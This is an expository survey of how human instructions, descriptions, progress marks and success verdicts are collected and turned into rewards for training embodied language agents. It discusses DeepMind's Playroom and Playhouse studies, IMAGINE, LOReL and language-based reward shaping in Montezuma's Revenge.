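# Human annotation of goal achievement for training embodied language agents

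## Language goals, human partners and learned rewards

An embodied language agent is a program that perceives and acts in a simulated or physical world and takes its goals in natural language. The world may be a computer-generated house full of toys or the table in front of a robot arm. The goal may be anything a person can ask for there, such as fetching the banana from the pantry, opening the right-hand drawer, or saying how many chairs are in the room. Training such an agent requires a signal that it met its goal. In the founding studies, mostly from 2019 to 2023, some researchers asked people for that signal, while others wrote a program that produced it from the simulator's internal state. A social partner is anyone or anything that tells the agent in words what it has done or should do, and a program in that role is called a simulated partner.

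### Why a program cannot easily check a request

Many of these agents learn at least partly by reinforcement learning. The agent observes the world, acts, and receives a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, so that actions that led to high reward become more frequent. Learning takes many attempts and each one needs a reward, so the procedure that computes the reward must be accurate and require few resources to run. In a video game, the existing score can serve as the reward.

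Requests in ordinary language come with no score for how well an agent fulfils them. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by the Interactive Agents Team at the AI company DeepMind, uses the request to "set a cup down near you" to illustrate why such a score is hard to program. The program has to recognise the many ways people word the request and the many ways the agent can fulfil it, on the floor or on a table, to the left or to the right, with a cup of any colour. A programmer could read the cup's position from the simulator and test whether it lies within, say, half a metre of the speaker, but that distance is a guess at what "near" means, and a poor one in a large room.

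Simpler requests are also hard to check with a program. The same team pointed out in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) that to check "lift", a programmer must decide how high counts as lifted and how that height changes with the object. A question such as "what are you looking at right now" has no short list of right answers. Sometimes the speaker's intention is the wrong test. In a recording the team described in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), one person asked another to lift "the object next to the magenta table", apparently meaning a red toy aeroplane. The other person lifted a blue keyboard that was beside the table. The researchers counted this as a success because the keyboard matched the words, but a script that checked for the aeroplane would have recorded a failure.

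Scripted checks are still possible for a handful of fixed tasks. The team wrote checks for six tasks and trained agents on them. The agents did well on those tasks but badly on the requests that people actually made, so the scripts had rewarded something narrower than following instructions.

### Agents that choose their own goals

One line of research starts from autotelic agents (from the Greek for "self" and "goal"), which set their own goals and learn to achieve them from their own learning signals. Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) adopted this definition in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*. Such an agent needs an internal test of success. *A Song of Ice and Fire* (2023) expresses this test as a function, R: S × A × G → {0, 1}, which takes a state of the world, an action and a goal and returns 1 if the agent has met the goal and 0 if not.

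Sentences make convenient goals for these agents. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (2022) gives the example of "Go to the garden", which remains the same goal whatever the colour of the sky. The agent can also recombine the words of old goals into new ones. But the agent still needs a source for the words and their connection with events in the world. Sigaud and colleagues observed that an agent that decided everything for itself, with no regard for human needs, would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They proposed agents that choose their own goals while people influence the choice by teaching. A social partner who describes what the agent has just done provides the vocabulary and some of this influence, because the agent can adopt each description as a later goal.

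### IMAGINE and its simulated partner

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduces IMAGINE, an agent built on this plan. It acts in a flat simulated world called Playground, where each scene holds three objects drawn from 32 types, including lions, cacti, sofas and water. The agent can move, grasp things, and make animals and plants grow by bringing them supplies. A grammar with three verbs (go, grasp, grow) generates the 256 goals achievable there, such as "grasp red cat".

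The social partner in IMAGINE was a program. Colas and colleagues called it a "hard-coded surrogate" for a human caregiver, and no person took part in the agent's training. An episode ran as follows:

1. The agent picked a goal sentence, and the partner program placed the objects that the goal required in the scene, along with others.
2. The agent acted until the episode ended.
3. The program read the final state from the simulator and returned every sentence in its repertoire that was true of it, for example "you grasp red door".
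4. The agent dropped the word "you" and added "grasp red door" to its list of known goals.
5. The final state paired with each described goal became an example of success. The same state paired with every other known goal became an example of failure.

The system used these examples to train a goal-achievement function, a neural network that takes a state and a goal sentence and outputs yes or no. The system then used these outputs as the reward for training the policy, including on goals the agent had not been pursuing when it reached a given state.

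They also worked for goals the partner had never described. IMAGINE composed new sentences by swapping words that appeared in the same position in sentences it already had. For example, it could form "grow green tree" from "grasp red lion", "grow red lion" and "grasp green tree". The partner's descriptions covered growing animals, which take food or water, but never growing plants, which take only water. Before the agent practised on the invented goals, it brought plants food and water equally often. But the goal-achievement function returned yes only when a plant had received water, and with that reward the agent learned to bring water more often. The average success rate on goals absent from all the descriptions was 76% with invented goals and 51% without them.

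Step 5 matters most if a person replaces the program. An agent that ends an episode holding a red door has also satisfied "grasp any door", "grasp red furniture" and "grasp any red thing". The program listed every goal the agent had satisfied, so any known goal missing from the list was a real failure. A person would more likely mention only the red door, and the same rule would then label the other three goals as failures even though the agent had achieved them.

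Colas and colleagues tested some departures from this ideal. When the partner was present in a random 10% of episodes, agents that invented goals did as well on the undescribed goals as agents that invented none and always had the partner. They did even better when the same amount of feedback came all at the start of training. In another test, the program gave one positive and one negative description per episode, and the agents that invented goals again matched those that had full feedback but invented none. The researchers thought these results opened a way to use descriptions from people. The results are encouraging about the amount of feedback needed, but the reduced feedback still included an explicit negative, which someone simply describing what happened would not normally give, and every description was still true. Colas and colleagues left unreliable descriptions to future work.

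The hope of replacing the program with a person predates IMAGINE. In *Language Grounding through Social Interactions and Curiosity-Driven Multi-Goal Learning*, Lair, Colas and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated robot arm with a partner that was a function with a hard-coded list of 51 goals, and said that a human could in theory replace it. A person would know intuitively which goals are achievable, so nobody would have to write the list.

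Since then, goals have become much easier to generate. Colas and colleagues avoided pretrained language models because they wanted an agent that began without knowledge of language. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), a pretrained model generates its own goals after receiving a user's prompt. However, generating a fluent goal does not establish whether the agent achieved it.

### Four things a person can supply

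Suppose the goal is "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom", an example from the Interactive Agents Team's guidance for its raters. A person can contribute to the agent's training in four ways.

An instruction is a request that one participant, the setter, gives to another, the solver, to carry out. The solver may be a human or an agent. The instruction sets the goal before the solver acts, but does not show whether the solver reached it. When the solver is a person, a recording of the response shows one way of doing the task. DeepMind collected many such recordings.

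A description is a sentence written after the fact, such as "the agent put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom". Descriptions can make use of failed attempts. If the duck ended up on the bed, the describer can report that, and the attempt becomes an example of success at a different goal. However, it is unclear why a describer left something out. Someone who writes "the agent went into the bedroom" may have thought the duck too obvious to mention, or may not have seen one. A sentence can also fit several outcomes, as "Pick up the marker" fits picking up either the blue marker or the green one, and the same outcome can be described in several ways. Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, when crowd workers described recordings of a robot.

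A progress mark is a positive or negative mark that a rater places at a moment in a recording. In the duck example, DeepMind told raters to place a positive mark when the solver picks up the duck, when it enters the bedroom and when it places the duck on the shelf. Raters were to place a negative mark when the solver picks up another object, wanders into the wrong room or knocks things over. The marks show where an attempt went well or badly, which is useful when the attempt is long. They do not show how much progress the solver made at each moment. Picking up the duck and placing it on the shelf each earn one positive mark, so several positive marks do not establish that the duck reached the shelf.

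A verdict is a yes-or-no judgement of whether the solver achieved the stated goal, which the instruction alone doesn't show. It applies only to that goal. The solver gets the same "no" whether it left the duck on the bed or never moved. Some verdicts also include a time. In the procedure of *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, the rater places a single marker at the first moment of success or failure.

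Descriptions and verdicts differ mostly in who decides what the annotator comments on. Annotators who write descriptions choose which facts to report, so a learning system that needs examples of failure must infer them from what the descriptions omit, as IMAGINE did. Annotators who judge whether a given goal was achieved label failures as readily as successes, but someone has to ask them about each goal of interest separately.

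### From labels to training

Recordings of people at work can train an agent with no reward at all. In behavioural cloning, the agent learns to reproduce recorded human actions. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) sets this up as minimising

−Σ ln π(aₜ | o≤ₜ),

where aₜ is the action the person took at time t, o≤ₜ is everything the person had observed up to then, and π is the probability that the agent's policy gives to that action. Minimising the sum makes the human's choices more probable. The formula gives every action the same weight, so a moment of standing still counts as much as the grasp that decides the task, and it contains no term for whether the task succeeded.

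Verdicts do carry that information, but they are of little use at the start of training. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* considers an untrained agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts. A judge would answer "no" about a thousand times before the first "yes", and the learning algorithm can't distinguish between attempts that all get the same answer. Solvers in that study took 28 seconds per task on average, and at that pace it would take nearly eight hours of watching to see one success. The team therefore argued for imitating people first and collecting judgements once the agent succeeds reasonably often.

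People cannot watch every attempt an agent makes during reinforcement learning. Researchers usually have people label a sample of attempts, then use those labels to train a network called a reward model. The reward model scores the remaining attempts, and an algorithm trains the agent on those scores. A success detector is a reward model that outputs whether the agent achieved a stated goal. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) gave their network a video clip and a question about it, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" Such a detector can supply the reward during training or replace human judges when researchers compare finished agents. IMAGINE's goal-achievement function served the same purpose, but its training labels came from a program.

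Ordinary accuracy flatters a success detector when successes are rare. If an agent fails 90 attempts out of 100, a detector that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time and useless. Researchers therefore report balanced accuracy:

½ × (share of true successes labelled "yes" + share of true failures labelled "no").

A detector that always answers "no" scores 0% on successes and 100% on failures, which averages to 50%, the same as guessing. The human raters in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* scored close to 90% on the same measure for a set of reference episodes.

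That figure reflects one of the main differences between a person and a simulated partner. A program that reads the simulator's state gives the same answer every time, is available at any hour, and needs only computation. Whether people can practically take its place depends on volume, consistency and resources. Volume is the number of labels that training needs, which grows with the variety of goals and of ways to meet them. Consistency is how often different people, or the same person on different days, give the same label to the same behaviour; one rater may accept a duck balanced on the edge of the shelf where another does not. The resources required are chiefly human time. DeepMind's live evaluations took about 2,200 five-minute episodes per agent, or more than 180 hours of interaction, and judging recordings instead cut the human hours by a factor of more than six. Improving one of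 the three can worsen another. For example, if the number of hours is fixed, having a second person judge every recording to check consistency halves the number of recordings that get a label.

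## Recordings of one person instructing another

DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team began by recording pairs of people as one asked for something and the other did it. The team built two corpora this way, each in a different simulated world. The Playroom (2020) is an L-shaped room of toys, shelves and furniture, with walls up to ten metres long. The Playhouse (2021) has several rooms, such as a living room, a pantry and a bathroom. In both worlds, the software rearranges the layout and objects for every episode. Each participant moves a virtual robot and types messages to the other.

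### The language game

The team called each exchange a language game. In the Playroom, as *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* describes it, a game ran as follows:

1. The setter saw a written prompt, such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects". The solver did not see it.
2. The setter looked around the room, improvised an instruction that fitted both the prompt and the objects there, and typed it. This took 26 seconds on average.
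3. The solver carried out the instruction or typed an answer.
4. The setter pressed a key to end the episode, either because the solver had succeeded or because the solver clearly would not. Without a key press, the episode ended after two minutes.

The participants were contractors on a fixed hourly rate. They sat apart and did not know who their partner was. They swapped roles every 30 minutes and changed partners every hour, so everyone supplied both requests and responses, and pairs had little time to develop their own habits.

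Each prompt specified the type of request, and the setter chose the object and the wording. The team reported 24 base prompts, but its appendix lists 17. Those listed range from going somewhere and lifting something to counting objects and saying where one is. In some episodes the software added a modifier, such as "Try to refer to objects by colour". Other modifiers called for negations or for words such as "behind" and "between", and one banned the words "bed", "door" and "window". The team found that modifiers made the language more varied, because setters had to identify objects by something other than their names.

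Some episodes gave the setter more freedom. One Playroom prompt, used in 14,582 of the 610,608 episodes (2.4%), let the setter choose any activity. In the Playhouse, the team also collected free-form instructions, which participants had to judge similar to the prompted ones. One setter told the solver to pick any object and use it to knock a tennis ball off a stool so that the ball rolled near the clock. *Creating Interactive Agents with Imitation Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) reproduces an episode in which the requests build on one another. The setter has the solver put a television on a ledge and place two chairs facing it, then invites the solver over to watch and asks what is on, and the solver answers "Trees and pond".

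*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* explains why the researchers gave participants prompts instead of letting them play freely or scripting their requests in full. Adults have complicated intentions and take simple skills for granted, so free play might contain few plain examples of identifying an object. It might also settle into a few favourite activities and contain undesirable biases. Full scripts would have required the researchers to foresee every kind of request worth learning. With prompts, the researchers could choose the mix of skills while the participants supplied the ambiguity and variety of ordinary speech.

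The name "setter-solver" also refers to an unrelated method that involves no humans. In *Automated curricula through setter-solver interactions* (2019), one trained network proposes tasks to another, and a third, the judge, estimates whether the tasks are feasible.

### What people asked for and how well others complied

| | Playroom (2020) | Playhouse (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes | 549,468 | 275,676 |
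| Held-out episodes | 61,140 | 34,399 |
| Episode length | 55 seconds on average | 5 minutes |
| Instructions per episode | about 1 | about 4 |
| Unique setter instructions | 320,144 | 778,808 |
| Average words per instruction | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Average time per instruction | 28 seconds | 39 seconds |

The Playroom corpus has about one unique instruction for every two episodes, and roughly two in three Playhouse instructions are unique. The team treated each unique Playroom instruction as a unique task, but this count measures variety of wording. Two phrasings of the same request count as two tasks, and "lift the duck" counts as one even though finding the duck is a new problem in every room.

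The corpora are better evidence of how people word requests than of what they would choose to ask for. Playroom has 49,263 episodes from the plain prompt to lift something because the team issued it that often, and most of the other proportions also reflect how often the team issued each prompt. Paid participants in a room of toys may also want different things from people with a robot at home.

The recordings give firmer evidence about compliance. Raters who watched Playroom episodes afterwards judged that people succeeded more than 90% of the time in both roles, and 93.27% of the time when the solver had an instruction to carry out. The team also had people attempt six tasks with scripted checks. They passed 93% of the lifting tasks, but only 73% of those that required naming an object's colour and 65% of those that required putting one object near another, which the script defined as within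 one metre. The team's explanation was that people's sense of when they had finished did not always match the programmed definition.

Players are idle for much of each recording. The Playhouse statistics include an average "idling proportion" of 0.69, which the team did not define. If it refers to the solver, solvers were idle for 69% of the time. That is plausible, because four instructions at 39 seconds each fill only about half of a five-minute episode, and the solver has to wait while the setter explores and types. An agent that copied such recordings step by step would mostly learn to stand still, so for the 2020 agent, the team shortened every idle stretch to two time steps. Speech was rarer than movement, so the team weighted errors in predicting words 50 times as heavily as errors in predicting movement.

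### A reward drawn from demonstrations alone

Another weakness of behavioural cloning is that a mistake can put the agent in a situation that no recorded person was ever in, so the recordings do not show how to recover. The 2020 agent therefore also practised in the Playroom and received a reward. The team produced this reward without asking anyone to judge success. They used a variant of generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell human behaviour from the agent's.

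The discriminator receives about one second of the solver's view together with the instruction. Its output, D, is an estimate of the probability that the sequence comes from a human recording. During training, human recordings are the positive examples and the agent's own attempts are the negative ones. The agent's reward at each step is

r = −ln(1 − D).

A sequence that the discriminator rates as 10% likely to be human receives a reward of 0.11, one rated at 50% receives 0.69, and one rated at 90% receives 2.30. As reinforcement learning changes the agent's behaviour, the discriminator keeps training against the new behaviour.

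A discriminator can also tell people from agents by memorising irrelevant details, such as the colour of a patch of pixels in one recording. To discourage this, the team randomly cropped, rotated and distorted the images. It also trained the discriminator to recognise whether a view and an instruction came from the same episode, and gave this task 100 times the weight of telling people from agents.

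In one example from *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, the resulting reward depended on the instruction. The setter asked for a white robot on the bed, and the reward rose when the agent found the robot and again when it put the robot down. The team then ran the discriminator over the same episode with "white" changed to "red". There was no red robot in the room, and the reward stayed low. A single example doesn't show how often the discriminator made this distinction.

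This reward differs from one learned from human judgements because its training labels record whether a person or the agent acted, not whether the action worked. An attempt by the agent is a negative example even if it places the robot perfectly, and a recording of a person is a positive example even if they pick up the wrong toy. The method can still work because people usually do what the setter asked, so an agent that acts as a person would after hearing the instruction will usually achieve the goal.

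The discriminator's reward also stops favouring one action over another once the agent behaves so much like the recorded people that each situation is equally common in both sets of examples. The best possible discriminator then outputs ½ everywhere, so every step earns 0.69. A reward model trained on verdicts or progress marks could still give a higher reward to the successful one of two equally human-looking attempts. The discriminator's one-second window was also too short to cover a typical task from start to finish.

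In a simpler test, the reward did not work without cloning. The team trained agents on 40,498 successful recordings of people putting a named object on a bed. An agent that learned only from the discriminator's reward did not improve. An agent trained only by cloning seemed to put objects on the bed at random. Combining the two methods gave reasonable results.

Practice also requires instructions. The team had one agent play both roles, but early in training its instructions as setter were often wrong or impossible to follow, so the team used setter replay for half of the practice episodes. In setter replay, the software restored the room from a recorded episode and played back the human setter's words and movements while the agent acted freely as solver. However, a recorded setter cannot answer a question or step out of the way. The agent was still an unreliable setter after training. When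 it named an object and its colour, that object was in the room 69% of the time, compared with 87% for people.

### How people judged the resulting agents

The team also used setter replay for evaluation. It paired recorded setters from the held-out episodes with an agent as solver, and human raters scored recordings of the resulting episodes. The raters could skip backwards and forwards through each recording, and they scored around 10,000 episodes per agent. The team left out two prompts, one for handing over an object and one for doing two things in a row, because they required more cooperation than a replayed setter could give.

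Raters decided whether the solver had succeeded and, if so, marked when success first occurred. The team had originally planned to have raters draw a curve showing how well the solver was doing throughout the episode, but this took too long, and the curves were hard to keep consistent across raters and prompts. The team also trimmed each clip to start when the setter gave the instruction and last at most a minute. Clips stopped five seconds after the solver first spoke, so only the first answer to a question counted.

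Raters judged that the agent trained only by cloning succeeded in 20% of episodes. The success rate rose to 37% after adding two training objectives that helped the network connect words with visual input, then to 47% with the discriminator reward, and to 57% with setter replay during training. When people played the setter live with this last agent, raters scored it at 59%, perhaps because a live setter can move aside.

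The two agents trained with the discriminator reward were worse than the others at predicting what people did in held-out recordings, yet they succeeded more often. In this study, closeness to recorded human actions was a poor measure of whether an agent achieved its goals. The team saw a similar result in 2021, when agents did better with human judges if training continued past the point where they predicted held-out recordings best.

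The 2021 agent, MIA (Multimodal Interactive Agent), was trained without the discriminator or the practice. It learned from the solvers' side of the Playhouse recordings through behavioural cloning, and was also trained to recognise whether a view and an instruction belonged together. People then played the setter with MIA and judged whether it had carried out each instruction. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* gives its success rate as 75% in the abstract, but as over 70% in the results, where 75% is MIA's score as a share of the human score. The second version, which Abramson and colleagues repeat, is probably right, because it implies that human solvers succeeded about 93% of the time, close to the figure from the Playroom.

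The setters in this test made the same sorts of request as they had made to people and did not look for ways to make the agent fail, so the result is weak evidence of how MIA would handle people who did. It is also not directly comparable with the 57% of 2020, because the world, the recordings and the judges had all changed. For a closer comparison, the team trained MIA on the old Playroom recordings. It beat the 2020 cloning agent by 20% on average on the scripted tasks, even though the earlier agent had learned with the help of information from the simulator about which objects were in view. No two live sessions are the same, a problem the team later addressed with the Standardised Test Suite, a fixed set of recorded scenarios.

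### What the recordings leave out

An agent trained on recordings can recombine what they contain. A 2020 agent trained without the roughly 23,000 episodes that had an orange duck in the room still handled orange ducks almost as well as one trained on every episode. It had seen other orange objects and ducks of other colours. Recombining does not help with words that are absent from the recordings. MIA, for example, could not clear a table until the team added about an hour of recordings of people doing so.

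If people succeed 93% of the time, only about seven in a hundred recorded episodes show a failure, and nothing in the recordings identifies which ones. Setters pressed the same key whether they were satisfied or had given up. The team acknowledged that its data also included misspellings, clumsiness and lapses of attention, which an agent that only imitates will copy along with the skill. To train a system to recognize failure, people must label the recordings afterward or judge attempts by agents, which fail much more often.

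The people in the recordings also didn't mark the moment that decided whether a task succeeded. A Playroom task took 859 recorded time steps on average, and the decisive grasp may have taken only a few. Setters tended to stop soon after the solver succeeded, so the end of a Playroom episode roughly indicates when the success occurred. In the Playhouse, where setters gave several instructions in five minutes, the nearest equivalent is the setter's next instruction, which could mean that the last one had gone well or that the setter had moved on.

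The recordings do show that the request came before the action, which is partly why researchers have kept the procedure. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) used it as one of several ways to collect human play across more than ten simulated environments, with the setter and solver now sharing one view. *SIMA 2* (2025) combined it with recordings that people labelled afterwards. Labelling afterwards allows for natural and varied play, but the labels are guesses about what the player was trying to do. An instruction that the solver heard before acting has a closer causal link to what the solver did.

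## Crowd workers describing what a robot did

When a setter gives the instruction first, every episode takes up a second person's time, and nearly all the episodes show success. A robot that learns by trial and error, by contrast, produces hours of video in which nobody gave an instruction and many attempts failed. To use this video, researchers have paid people to watch it afterwards and write down what the robot did. The clearest example of a reward learned from these descriptions is LOReL (Language-conditioned Offline Reward Learning), which Nair and colleagues built in 2021. "Offline" means that the system learns from a fixed set of recordings and gathers no new experience during training.

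### What the workers wrote

The recordings came from another project, in which a robot arm practised opening drawers, grasping objects and inserting plugs at a desk with two drawers and a cabinet. The arm's policy was still learning, so some episodes show a completed task and others show nearly random motion. Nair and colleagues posted the project's 3,000 episodes, each 50 time steps long, unchanged on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They collected 6,000 descriptions, two per episode.

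The workers saw the robot from three camera angles and followed these rules:

- Summarise the robot's behaviour in the form of a command, such as "Open the left drawer" and not "Opening the left drawer".
- Write only what the robot completed. If it tried to pick up a marker and failed, write "Reach to the marker" or "Grasp next to the marker".
- If the robot completed nothing, write something like "Do nothing" or "Wave the arm in the air".
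- If the robot is out of view or its behaviour is unclear, report that instead.

Workers write each description as a command, so it can later serve as an instruction. Because of the rule about completion, they also judge whether the robot succeeded, but at a goal they picked themselves.

The 6,000 descriptions include 1,699 different sentences. Nair and colleagues then removed the episodes in which workers had written that the robot did nothing or that they could not tell what it did. This excluded nearly half of the recordings and left 1,600 episodes for training the reward model.

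The examples in the rules seem to have influenced the workers' wording. Five of the 25 most common sentences in the remaining data repeat an example word for word, including "open the left drawer" (140 times) and the rather unnatural "grasp next to the marker" (25 times). These sentences may also have been common because they described common events.

### From a description to a reward

LOReL's reward model is a classifier, R(s₀, s, l). It takes the image at the start of an episode, the current image and a command, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The number estimates how likely it is that going from s₀ to s carries out the command l. The classifier receives no actions and no images from in between. Nair and colleagues assumed only that whatever changed between the start and end of an episode satisfied the sentence that the worker wrote about it. They trained the classifier by minimising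 the binary cross-entropy,

−E₊[ln R(s₀, s, l)] − E₋[ln(1 − R(s₀, s, l))],

where E₊ is the average over examples labelled as successes and E₋ is the average over examples labelled as failures. An output of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if the example is a success and 2.30 if it is a failure.

The workers' descriptions supply only successes, so the researchers had to construct the failures. Suppose that in one episode the robot pulls the left drawer open, and a worker writes "open the left drawer". The episode and its description produce these training examples:

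1. The first image, the last image and "open the left drawer" form a success.
2. Any image from the first quarter of the episode, paired with any image from the last quarter, also counts as a success. This turns one pair into roughly 150. Some of the labels are wrong, for example if the drawer moved only in the last few time steps.
3. The first and last images of an episode with a different description, such as "reach the stapler", form a failure when paired with "open the left drawer".
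4. The original images in reverse order form another failure. The last image becomes the start and the first becomes the end, so the drawer appears to close.

Step 3 produces errors because it treats any difference in wording as a difference in meaning. Another 101 descriptions in the data read "open left drawer". The software counts those episodes as failures at "open the left drawer", although they show the robot opening it. If the software samples episodes evenly, at least 3% of this command's failures from step 3 are false for this reason.

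Vague descriptions cause the same error. "Open the drawer" and "open drawer" together appear 86 times, and some of those episodes must show the left drawer, yet they count as failures at opening it. Likewise, all 241 episodes with left-drawer labels count as failures at "open the drawer", even though the robot did open a drawer. IMAGINE's simulated partner avoided this problem because it listed every known goal that the agent had met.

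The reversed pairs in step 4 are wrong for commands that have no direction. A stapler moves whether it is pushed left or right, so both orders satisfy "move the stapler". For the descriptions "open and close the drawer" and "open and close the left drawer" (53 together), the drawer is shut at both the start and the end, so two images contain little evidence that anything happened. Nair and colleagues acknowledged that LOReL can't represent tasks that depend on how the robot got to the end state, such as closing a drawer slowly.

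The researchers expected some false failures but found the classifier useful anyway, probably for two reasons. First, correct examples far outnumber the false ones. Second, a fixed network, pretrained on text, converts each command into numbers before the classifier receives it. Two phrasings of a command get similar numbers, so the many true successes for "open left drawer" also raise the scores for "open the left drawer".

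### Results on the robot

Nair and colleagues used the reward for planning and did not train a policy with it. A separate network, trained without any descriptions, predicts the camera images that would follow a given sequence of actions. For each command, the planner samples 48 sequences of five actions, predicts the images each would produce and scores them with R. It then samples new sequences close to the best ones, for three rounds in total, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring sequence. The planner chooses the next five actions in the same way, and continues until 30 time steps have passed.

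The researchers tested five commands, ten times each. They also retrained the classifier with one ingredient missing at a time.

| Command | Full LOReL | No reversed pairs | "Do nothing" episodes kept | First and last images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left drawer | 90% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Open the right drawer | 40% | 0% | 20% | 30% |
| Move the stapler | 50% | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| Reach the marker | 70% | 70% | 0% | 10% |
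| Reach the cabinet | 80% | 80% | 30% | 20% |
| Average | 66% | 36% | 26% | 32% |

A person used modest standards to judge whether each trial succeeded. A drawer that started slightly open had to move an inch, and any movement of the stapler counted as success.

Ten trials are too few to estimate the success rate on a single command precisely. Nine successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, and five out of ten with a rate from about 19% to 81%. The table therefore can't establish that LOReL is better at reaching the cabinet than at moving the stapler, or that performance on the stapler task improves when the classifier trains on only the first and last images.

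Across all commands, the full system succeeded in 33 of 50 trials, and the reduced versions succeeded in 18, 13 and 16. If the trials are independent, the full system's lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but the order of the three reduced versions could easily be. Nair and colleagues report no repeated training runs for the robot, so some of the lead may come from one classifier having trained unusually well or badly. They compared LOReL with other methods only in simulation.

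The ablation most relevant to the human labels kept the "do nothing" episodes. According to Nair and colleagues, workers often wrote "do nothing" when they were unsure, so the label covered both episodes where the robot was idle and episodes where the worker was unsure. Almost half the data had this label, so these episodes could crowd out the examples that distinguish one command from another. They were easy to remove because the workers' descriptions identified them.

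Without the reversed pairs, the robot reached for things as well as before, but its success at moving a drawer or the stapler fell from 18 in 30 attempts to 3 in 30. The researchers attribute this to the classifier overfitting to the objects in view. A drawer is visible in every image of an episode about drawers, so a classifier that never has to tell opening from closing can score well in training by recognising the drawer. The stapler result is odd, because reversing the images produces wrong labels for that command. Perhaps the pairs help by forcing the classifier to use the start image.

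### Simulated results with a program's labels

The larger experiments in the same study used no human descriptions for training. A simulated arm made random movements for 50,000 episodes. A program compared the positions of a drawer, a faucet and two mugs at the start and end of each episode, wrote a phrase for every change, and joined the phrases with "and". It wrote "Do nothing" only if nothing had moved.

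With these labels, LOReL succeeded 56% of the time across six tasks, with 300 trials per task. It beat behavioural cloning on the same data by more than 25%, because the random actions were poor examples to copy. Its success rate fell to 27% without the failures taken from other episodes. Removing the reversed pairs barely changed the rate (55%), unlike in the robot results. The researchers attributed this to the unchanging scene and the much larger dataset.

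People contributed only at the test stage, when nine volunteers reworded the commands, changing "Turn faucet left" to "Spin nozzle left", for example. LOReL still succeeded 46% of the time. This is good evidence that a pretrained language network helps with unfamiliar phrasing from users, but it doesn't show how well training on people's descriptions works, because the program that wrote the training descriptions never overlooked a change or wrote "Do nothing" out of doubt.

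### Descriptions as hints in a video game

Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) made an earlier, less demanding use of crowd descriptions in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. They worked with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a character climbs ladders and jumps over skulls. They set 15 tasks, each with a reward of 1 for reaching a certain spot and 0 otherwise. An agent exploring at random rarely earns that reward, so they added small rewards along the way, a technique called reward shaping.

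The researchers cut recordings of human players into 2,708 three-second clips and showed each clip to three Mechanical Turk workers. The workers wrote what they would tell a friend to get them to play that way. Each worker described six clips, and the researchers discarded all six descriptions if any was a generic remark such as "Good game!" or if all six were nearly the same. They kept 6,870 descriptions but did not check whether each one matched its clip. Those they kept include "wait" and "ladder dwon and running this away".

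A network then learned to judge whether a description was related to a player's actions. Its input was the description and a list, f, of the share of time spent on each of the game's 18 actions. As in LOReL, the failures were constructed, either by pairing actions with a description from elsewhere in the data or by making up random actions. The extra reward at each step was

r = γφ(fₜ) − φ(fₜ₋₁), with φ = p(related) − p(unrelated),

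where γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. If the agent's actions come to match the description better and φ rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the agent receives about 0.3. If it then drifts away from the description, it loses about the same amount. Since the gains and losses cancel, the policy that is best for reaching the goal remains the best with the extra reward. A bad description can slow the agent down but can't change what counts as success. LOReL has no such protection, because its description-trained classifier is the only reward.

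After 500,000 time steps, agents with the extra reward had completed an average of 1,529 episodes, compared with 903 for agents without it. They learned faster on 11 tasks and more slowly on one, with no clear difference on the other three. Cao, Ramachandra and Yu later extended the network in *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and reported more completed tasks on average in the same game.

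Two of the tasks show how particular flaws in a description affected the reward. In one, workers described a route that went left under some skulls and then down a ladder. Two of the three descriptions mentioned going down, and agents trained with either learned faster than agents with no extra reward. The third ended with "go under the skulls". With that description, the network's score fell as the agent went down more often, and the agent learned no faster than it did without the extra reward.

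The task on which agents got worse involved the word "jump". Goyal and colleagues suspected that people use the word for jumping up, left and right, which the game treats as separate actions, and that players usually jump while moving. The network therefore never linked the word reliably to an action. On another task, the researchers added considerable random noise to the network's output, and agents still learned faster than without the extra reward. Random noise seems to do less harm than consistently misinterpreting a word.

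### Descriptions that train a policy

In hindsight instruction labelling, a description serves as the instruction for behavioural cloning, as if someone had said it before the action. Lynch and Sermanet (2020), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, started from about seven hours of recordings of people using a simulated robot arm to play freely with the objects at a desk. They showed workers 10,000 random clips of one to two seconds and asked, "How do I go from start to finish?"

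Each worker wrote one sentence per clip. The researchers had tried asking for several, but workers found it hard to describe a simple action in different ways, and the same budget covered fewer clips. The researchers told workers to describe only the main actions, because "open the drawer" is a more likely request than a list of hand movements.

The labelled clips were about 0.1% of the total. The policy learned most of its motor skill from the unlabelled clips, with each clip's final image as the goal, and used the labelled ones to connect sentences with goals. It carried out 68.6% of single commands across 18 tasks. A policy given goal images instead of sentences managed 66.4%, so replacing images with people's sentences did not measurably reduce the success rate.

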